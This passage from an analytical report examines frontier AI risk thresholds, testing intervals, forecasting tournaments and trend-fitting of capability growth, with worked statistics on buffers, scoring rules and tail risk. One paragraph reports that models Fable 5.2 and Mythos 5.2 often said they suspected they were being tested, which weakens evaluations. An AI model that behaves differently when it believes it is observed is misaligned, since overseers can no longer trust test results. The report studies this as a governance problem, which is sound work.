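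The evidence is weaker on what the best-equipped users could do. CB-2 concerns a capable, well-funded team, and a single success would matter. The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which suggests that skilled people get more out of the model. If one expert team in 20 could produce a workable design with the model's help, there would still be a 44% chance (0.95^16) that none of the 16 expert teams in a trial would produce one.

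Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the CB-2 threshold. He objects that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have put the model above it, and he doubts that judging a series of modest improvements after the fact will give warning before a model crosses it. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That is candid, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is applying a high standard of evidence or raising the standard as scores rise. Anthropic could at least state before each trial which feasibility score would change its mind.

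### Doubling the pace of AI progress

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached a different threshold, for automated AI research. It counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. Acceleration is dramatic if Anthropic observes *or expects* progress at twice the earlier rate. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, so that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

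The condition of doubling the rate of progress requires two years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years in one would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because progress may not rise in proportion to the work that goes into it.

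METR studied Anthropic's internal data and published its conclusions on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

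Four days later, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. On 10 November, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz disputes the finding about Mythos 5.2, arguing that METR's estimate left Anthropic no basis for confidence.

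Outsiders can't resolve the dispute, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

The words "or expects" let Anthropic act before it had a model that crossed the threshold, which is useful when safeguards take months to build. They also make the threshold depend on forecasting. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged in a filing that it hasn't always recognised significant acceleration promptly and may fail to recognise it in time in future.

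When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic doesn't have to stop, but it must get an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers the model. These reports are its regular public assessments of its models' dangers. Anthropic has also promised to delay development in some circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the main training run of its next frontier model from November to January to raise its safety and security standards. Amodei described the delay as a proactive step rather than a response to any incident.

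### Safety margins and testing intervals

A company that tests its models only occasionally needs a safety buffer, because the models may improve before the next test. Anthropic's original policy from 2023 measured this buffer in effective compute, which combines actual compute with improvements in algorithms. The policy required Anthropic to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer, so if a model passed, one with up to six times as much effective compute should still be safe. Part of the buffer would therefore remain when the next test was due at a fourfold increase.

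The buffer didn't work as planned. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its methods couldn't confidently predict such a margin. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much models were likely to improve. It kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month limit with one based on six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing.

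In 2024, Google DeepMind similarly planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Anthropic no longer has a compute trigger. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses between reports for models that are significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Anthropic must publish the analysis of such a model when it deploys the model publicly, or, for an internal model, within 30 days of determining that the model significantly raises the relevant risks.

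When progress speeds up, a fixed interval in months allows more change between evaluations, whereas a compute trigger shortens the interval automatically. At Anthropic's example rate of ninefold growth a year, effective compute takes about 7.6 months to grow fourfold and 9.8 months to grow sixfold. If growth becomes twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, those times fall to 3.8 and 4.9 months. A six-month interval would then be longer than it takes to use up the entire old buffer.

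The time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, gives another idea of how much can change between assessments. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Researchers estimate the doubling time from trend lines fitted to past models. The table uses two recent estimates.

| Time since the last assessment | Horizon doubles every four months | Horizon doubles every 89 days |
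|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 5.2 times |

The table includes a seven-month row because a Risk Report can describe the situation up to 30 days before its publication, so its information could be about seven months old just before the next report comes out. If a model could complete ten-hour tasks at the start of that period, its successor might complete tasks of 34 to 52 hours by the end. The extra analyses should catch many such models, but they depend on Anthropic noticing that a model is significantly more capable or dangerous.

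A longer time horizon doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous. A fourfold increase might make no difference to biological risk, or it might let a model finish a network attack that it previously could only partly complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A margin based on average growth offers little protection against such a jump.

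### Do the frameworks promise too much?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, argues that company frameworks imply more confidence than the evidence allows. Naming a threshold, a test and a safeguard suggests that the company will notice danger in time and know how to handle it. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, then both at MIRI, argued in 2024 that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, and that tests can't reliably predict what future models will do.

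Anthropic adopted a sixfold buffer in its policy before it could measure one, and it now finds some abilities increasingly hard to rule out. Testing may also become less informative as models learn to recognise it. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

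One reply is that a company doesn't need an upper limit on a model's abilities if it adds safeguards whenever it is unsure, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The companies have also become more open about what they don't know. Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which safeguards will be enough for future models, and asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead of following a fixed list.

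Adding safeguards as a precaution works best against misuse by customers. Companies already know how to block biology requests, so they can start early and accept some false alarms. The approach works much less well for automated AI research, because some of the protections Anthropic recommends at that level would have to withstand top-tier states and malicious insiders, including a company's own chief executive. If nobody yet knows how to provide such protections, a company can't add them as a precaution, and the cautious choice is to stop or slow down. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional version of this commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

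MIRI's criticism is therefore strongest where a missed threshold would matter most. That isn't enough reason for companies to abandon the frameworks, since without them outsiders would know even less about the models. But a company would be more honest if it gave a probability when it said a model "has not reached" a threshold, and others could then check how often it had been right.

### Starting from an acceptable risk

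Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies derive their capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which requires them to decide first how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise a company can choose a capability level because it sounds alarming or is easy to test, without working out how much harm that level would allow. Setting the risk limit in advance also makes it harder to justify accepting more risk once a valuable model is ready.

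To use invented numbers, suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack. If it estimates that 100 groups a year would seriously attempt one, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in a million.

Suppose an attack has five independent stages, and a group without AI has a 10% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. To stay within the limit, the model must not raise that chance above 1.1 in 100,000, which corresponds to about 10.2% per stage. A model that raised the chance to 20% per stage would make the group 32 times as likely to complete the attack, an increase about 300 times as large as the limit allows.

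The estimate of 100 groups could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

| Groups attempting an attack each year | Allowed increase in each group's chance | Allowed success rate per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 10.2% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 16.2% |

The main objection to such estimates is that they are too unreliable to guide decisions. Koessler and colleagues agree that they are unreliable, so they would still base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds. The example partly supports that compromise. A hundredfold change in the number of groups moves the allowed success rate per stage only from 10.2% to 16.2%, because the effect is spread over five stages. Other errors matter more. Multiplying five average success rates gives the wrong answer if a model that helps with one stage usually helps with all of them, or if some groups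 are far more skilled than others.

Such a limit would also be hard to test. A trial would need nearly 500 people with the model and nearly 500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% and a 16% success rate at the usual 5% significance level. The Mythos 5.2 trial had 16 participants per scenario. A company that adopted the limit in this example would have to admit that its current tests couldn't show whether a model met it.

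A numerical threshold can create false precision, and a company could adjust its inputs until it got the threshold it wanted. But a company that uses a phrase such as "significantly help" has also accepted some level of risk without writing it down, so outsiders can't see which assumptions to challenge. The company could instead publish its estimates as ranges and set the capability threshold from the cautious end of each.

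## Forecasting panels and the probability of large gains

For an ability that no model has yet, those estimates can only come from a forecast. Regulators rely on forecasts too, even when nobody writes them down. A legislature that sets a compute threshold for the next few years is assuming something about how capable the models below it will become. The best public record of how such forecasts turn out comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which since 2022 has surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

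### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute designed the incentives to reward both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

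By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* re-examines the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
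| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If an event that forecasters gave a 10% chance happens, that is weak evidence that they underestimated its probability, since such events should happen one time in ten. Four such events are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how closely the four are linked.

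The participants underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The median superforecaster predicted $4.50 per kilogram and the median expert $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

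Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who predicts that nothing unusual will occur scores well on a record made up largely of non-events, so such a record is weak evidence of skill at predicting large gains. Accuracy on the short-run questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run catastrophe, so a regulator can't use the scores to decide whose estimates of that risk to trust.

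### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's newer project, in which 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, answer new questions roughly every month.

One survey question was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% predicted for 2030 soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

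The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 solved five problems in a set of only 15. A reader commented under the article that the previous leading models had solved one problem each, but not all the same one, and together had already solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but a single result on 15 problems is too little evidence to estimate by how much.

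The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the longest by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was still below the experts' median forecast, but about 84% of the increase they expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

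Neither case proves that the panel's tails were too thin, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's median is too low half the time. Judging the tails requires knowing what each person considered very unlikely, which the published medians don't show. Some panelists were far from the median, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030.

Some of the panel's questions are harder to score. Its question about artificial general intelligence asks when more than half of the panelists will *agree* that it exists, so the answer depends on future opinion as well as technology. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has already had to revise one report on the panel because of how it presented a question of this kind.

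### Forecasts that were too high

People who expect rapid progress have also made errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
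|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

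The forecasts were too high for software and public concern, and about right for mathematics. Among the benchmarks and revenue figures, forecasters most underestimated hacking and money. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to High during the year, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that they underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training. This is uncomfortable for regulators because even the forecasters most optimistic about AI's abilities were too low on hacking and weapons, two of the subjects that thresholds exist for.

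*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of very fast progress. It includes a prediction of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Within weeks, one author revised his model after criticism. The changes "noticeably but not greatly" lengthened his timelines, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, later graded it against events. Readers' comments on the results mention that its prediction for uplift, the speed-up researchers get from AI tools, scored badly. In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier again, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

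Revisions in both directions are a good sign. If a forecaster can predict that the next revision will be upward, the current forecast is too low. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its probability of full automation of AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 hadn't been unusually fast. The same blog's later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes several models in succession that exceeded its author's expectations, including some released after Claude Opus 4.5 had already surprised him.

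### Probability and exposure

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, objects to forecasting tournaments because forecasters typically predict whether something will happen, while a government or an insurer needs to know how much harm it is exposed to if it does. More accurate median forecasts wouldn't resolve this objection. Taleb and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind superforecasting, wrote a paper about this difference in 2013, and they now disagree about what it showed.

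Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the difference as an equation. If P(x) is the probability that harm exceeds x, then the contribution to expected harm from all outcomes beyond some threshold K is

G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ₖ^∞ P(x) dx

The first term counts each event beyond the threshold as exactly K of harm. The integral adds the harm above K, and can be much larger than the first term when the tail is heavy.

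The size of the gap is easy to work out for a Pareto tail, in which P(x) falls in proportion to x^(−α). The exponent α says how heavy the tail is, and lower values mean heavier tails. When α is above 1, the formula simplifies to

G(K) = K × P(K) × α/(α − 1)

Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance of an AI-assisted attack doing more than $1 billion of damage, so they would get identical scores in a tournament. Probability times threshold is $10 million, but the expected harm from such attacks also depends on α. A forecaster who thinks α is 3 expects $15 million of harm, while one who thinks it is 1.1 expects $110 million.

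| α | Expected harm, relative to probability × threshold | Share of average harm from events rarer than 1 in 100 | Growth in the 1-in-1,000 event if probabilities are ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times | 5% | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 10% | 3.2 times |
| 1.5 | 3 times | 22% | 4.6 times |
| 1.1 | 11 times | 66% | 8.1 times |

The last column applies another result from the same paper, that a small error in a probability can correspond to a huge error in size. If a forecaster assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an event whose true probability is 1 in 100, the real 1-in-1,000 event is 10^(1/α) times as large as the forecaster thinks.

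The third column shows how much of the average past events can miss. With 100 past events, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none exceeded the 1-in-100 level. If α is 1.1, two thirds of the true average comes from events beyond that level, so in that case the observed average will be far too low. In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, Pasquale Cirillo warns that even a million observations can be anecdotal under such conditions. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so no sample can be used to estimate it. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that α is below 1 for pandemic deaths.

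In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) conclude that nobody should make single-number forecasts of such variables. They call it a "masquerade" to use superforecasting tournaments to assess tails, and instead recommend precaution and extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They add that errors in a growth rate don't cancel out. If an epidemic is equally likely to double twice or four times, the average number of doublings is three, which suggests eightfold growth, but the average outcome is tenfold growth (the average of 4 and 16).

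Much, but not all, of this critique applies to AI. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong the panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro could be. Task length and harm have no such limit. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* put a 5% chance on a 50% time horizon of 24 hours or more. That forecast would be equally right if the time horizon turned out to be 25 hours or 250, although the two would have very different implications for safety. It is still unknown whether harm from AI has a tail like that of pandemics, so the critique identifies a possible error in forecasts but doesn't show that it has occurred.

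### What the tournaments were for

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that superforecasting was never meant to measure tails. American intelligence agencies sponsored the original tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions about the near future. The organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, because very rare events give no feedback. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasting programme's average Brier score, a measure of error, was 25% to 70% lower than its competitors' scores.

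Their main argument is that a skilled forecaster can catch more real threats for the same number of false alarms, while a policymaker decides how many false alarms are worth tolerating. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves based on tournament results. To catch half of all real threats, an ordinary forecaster raises false alarms in 31% of harmless cases and a superforecaster in 16%. To catch 99%, the ordinary forecaster's false-alarm rate rises to 96% and the superforecaster's to 90%.

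Those figures support Tetlock's side less than they seem to, because forecasting skill nearly halves the false alarms at a 50% catch rate but barely reduces them at 99%. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as needless scrutiny, as in this report's earlier illustration, a regulator wants a catch rate near 99%. At that rate, the choice of forecaster matters much less than the decision to be cautious.

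Tetlock and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that precaution also depends on probabilities. Someone can describe a catastrophic scenario for almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle accelerators. Taleb and his co-authors concede that some risk claims are frivolous, and separating those from the serious ones requires judging how likely they are. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if warning signs had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

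They also concede that, for statistical reasons, their training methods probably help less as events become rarer. Nobody has tested how rare events can be before the methods stop helping. For wars that kill millions, they agree that forecasters should give a whole distribution of outcomes instead of a single probability.

Taleb and colleagues were not persuaded, and in their 2023 reply they ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. It probably wouldn't, but a revision from 1% to 10% might. Neither side has shown which kind of improvement forecasters of AI can offer.

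Forecasting tournaments are suited to asking whether some model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP will be able to complete a given network attack by the end of next year, as long as the probability isn't tiny. The harm the attack would do depends on exposure, and a forecaster's good record on capability questions gives a regulator little information about that harm.

### How scoring treats rare events

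The usual measure of a forecast, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score has two parts. The first comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and even a forecaster who knew the true probability couldn't avoid it. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the true probability. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, this penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081. If the true chance of an event is 50% and a forecaster says 55%, the penalty is 0.0025, about 31 times as large. Yet most people would consider a tenfold underestimate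 of a catastrophe the worse mistake.

The logarithmic score reverses that order. The penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so a forecaster who called an event nearly impossible receives a very large penalty if it happens.

| Error | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Says 0.1% when the truth is 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Says 55% when the truth is 50% | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |

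Tetlock and colleagues mention the logarithmic score as one suited to tail risks, and the forecasting platform Metaculus uses a version of it to rank AI models. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, has used a rescaled Brier score since March 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the rescaling doesn't change any rankings, so it can't make the benchmark more sensitive to rare events.

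A different scoring rule doesn't make up for having too few questions. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another correctly says 1% on each of 38 independent questions, the number resolved in the 2022 tournament, there is a 68% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, the forecaster who was ten times too low wins under either scoring rule. With 100 questions, the chance is still 37%. The expected difference in average Brier scores would reach twice its standard error only with about 2,000 independent questions, and nobody has that many about AI catastrophes.

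Prizes can make the problem worse if only the top scorer wins, because an honest forecaster may then do better by gambling. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) simulates players who pick the question closest to 50% and change their answer to 0% or 100%. If the guess is right, they score zero on that question, the best possible score, which can be enough to overtake more careful rivals. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) argues against winner-takes-all prizes for much the same reason.

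Even a fair tournament can only rank forecasters against one another. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that differences in scores show who is closer to the true probabilities, even though those probabilities are unknown. If every forecaster underestimates the probability of large gains in AI, the winner may be the one who underestimates it least.

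Replacing human forecasters with AI systems doesn't solve this. AI systems probably now match superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But Good Judgment points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

### Medians, means and the lone dissenter

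A panel's headline figure is usually its median, the middle answer. Suppose nine people put the chance of a catastrophic jump in capability at 0.1%, and a tenth person says 20%. The median is 0.1%, the same as if the tenth person had agreed with the others, but the mean is 2.09%. Under the 0.1% cutoff for scrutiny used earlier, a regulator relying on the median would be indifferent about whether to act, while one relying on the mean would act, because it is about 20 times the cutoff.

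In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Medians also protect against typing errors and careless answers. A single answer can greatly change the mean, and here the 20% answer accounts for nearly all of the 2.09% mean.

The choice between the mean and the median should depend on why the dissenter disagrees. If each of the ten forecasters is equally likely to have the right model of the world, the mean is the correct probability. If the dissenter has misread the question, the median is better. A panel that collects written reasons can often tell which is the case, and a regulator could ask to see the reasons behind the highest 10% of answers whenever the mean and median differ by more than, say, a factor of five.

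Real disagreements can be much larger than this. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. One group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. If everyone in each group had given that group's figure, the overall median would have been the larger group's figure, even if that group had only one more member.

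Publishing only the middle of a panel's answers also makes the future look more certain than the panel thinks it is. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. If both parts are normally distributed and a regulator plans around a typical expert's 90% range, that range would cover only about 76% of the panel's combined distribution. The chance of an outcome above it would be about 12% according to the combined distribution, rather than the 5% the regulator assumes.

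### Counting exceedances

Banks have a standard way to check whether their models underestimate the chance of large losses. Each day a bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. Supervisors then backtest the model by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. Under the "traffic light" test that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision introduced in 1996, they count exceedances, days when the bank lost more than the stated amount, over 250 trading days. A correct model should produce two or three.

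| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Chance if the model is right (1% a day) | Chance if losses exceed the bound twice as often (2% a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3% |

In the yellow zone a bank may have to hold more capital, and in the red zone supervisors presume that its model is faulty. The test rarely rejects a good model, but it often passes a bad one. A bank whose losses exceed its bound twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The count also ignores the size of each loss, so it tests P(K) and not G(K). Taleb and colleagues observe that the hedge funds with the best track records were the most vulnerable in 2008.

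A regulator could apply the same idea to AI. It would ask forecasters for a score on a hacking test, for example, that they think next year's best result has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and check a year later. But it would have far fewer forecasts to check, because a year has 250 trading days but perhaps only ten AI results worth forecasting.

If the ten forecasts are independent and their bounds are right, two or more exceedances will happen by chance in 8.6% of years, and three or more in 1.2%. An alarm set at three exceedances would rarely be false, but if the true chance of exceeding each bound were 15%, three times what the forecasters said, it would sound in only 18% of years. Lowering the threshold to two would raise that to 46%, but would also produce a false alarm about every 12 years if the bounds were right. Two seems the better choice because missing an underestimated risk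 is much worse than a false alarm.

The 2025 survey is one of the few sources that let outsiders make this kind of check against actual outcomes. Some respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. According to Epoch AI, 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified did contain it, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for company revenue. The average over seven questions was about 77%, close to the 80% respondents claimed. So these forecasters weren't greatly overconfident on average, but their errors were concentrated in particular questions.

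The roughly 900 ranges covered only seven outcomes, so they are effectively a sample of seven, compared with a bank's 250 days. When revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, everyone who had assumed ordinary growth was wrong at the same time. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) argues more generally that people who judge from the same incomplete evidence tend to err in the same direction.

### When forecasts share a cause

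The outcomes of different AI forecasting questions are also correlated. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and hacking within months, and a chip shortage could slow progress in all three. So ten forecasts on such questions may contain much less information than ten forecasts on independent questions.

Suppose a general breakthrough happens in one year out of ten. Each bound has a 32% chance of being exceeded in a breakthrough year and a 2% chance in other years. The average is still 5%, so every individual forecast is right.

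| Exceedances among ten forecasts | Independent | Shared breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 74% |
| Two or more | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 6.8% |

Three exceedances are now nearly six times as likely, even though nobody has made a mistake, so the alarm is weaker evidence of thin tails. A clean record is also weaker evidence against thin tails, because years without any exceedance are more common, and a regulator who has seen several of them may only have been watching between breakthroughs.

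The same problem affects the four surprises from 2022. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the range is from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 12. The implied chance for each group lies somewhere between these extremes, and the organisers picked these four results from a longer list because they were surprising. The evidence still suggests that the superforecasters gave too little probability to rapid progress, but it is much weaker for the experts.

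Because AI results can share a cause, a regulator could ask forecasters for the chance that at least three of the ten bounds are exceeded in the same year, instead of asking for ten separate bounds. A forecaster who treated the questions as unrelated would say about 1%, while one who expected breakthroughs of the kind in the table would say about 7%. This joint forecast would be more useful than any of the ten separate ones to a government deciding how many evaluators to have ready.

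## Trend lines fitted to past models

Forecasters who set such bounds usually plot past models' results against release dates, fit a trend line and extend it. Companies and regulators do something similar, often less explicitly, when they choose a compute threshold or decide how many months may pass between tests. According to the overfitting critique, they tune the threshold or schedule to a pattern in a few past models that may not hold for the next one.

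Part of the problem arises even when the relation is stable. A fitted line tends to lie closer to the points used to fit it than to new ones. If a forecaster fits a line with p adjustable numbers to n models, and the models scatter around the true line with variance σ², the expected squared errors are

past models: σ² × (1 − p/n)

new models from the same period: σ² × (1 + p/n)

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. If a forecaster fits it to 12 models, the squared errors on new models will be about 1.4 times those on the old ones. With four adjustable numbers, the ratio will be 2. A company that bases its safety buffer on how far past models strayed from the line will make the buffer too small. Errors are even larger for models released after the fitted period, and these ratios don't account for a change in the trend itself, which a new training method could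 cause.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind is METR's time horizon, which takes two rounds of fitting. METR first times skilled people on software and research tasks that take anywhere from seconds to many hours. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. This horizon was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. If b is 0.86, for instance, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

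METR then plots the logarithm of h against the release dates of leading models and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Each model contributes one point, however many tasks it attempted. Some models are missing because METR lacks the capacity to evaluate every release, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The doubling time depends heavily on when the fitted period begins. The last column of the table shows how often a regulator would need to test to keep pace with each fourfold increase in the horizon.

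| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to go from 1-hour to 40-hour tasks | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 36 months | 14 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 23 months | 9 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 16 months | 6 months |

If the regulator tested models every 14 months and the horizon was really doubling every 89 days, it would grow about 25-fold between tests instead of fourfold.

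The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the implied growth from 4.6 to 7 times a year, even though the period was the same and the models were mostly the same.

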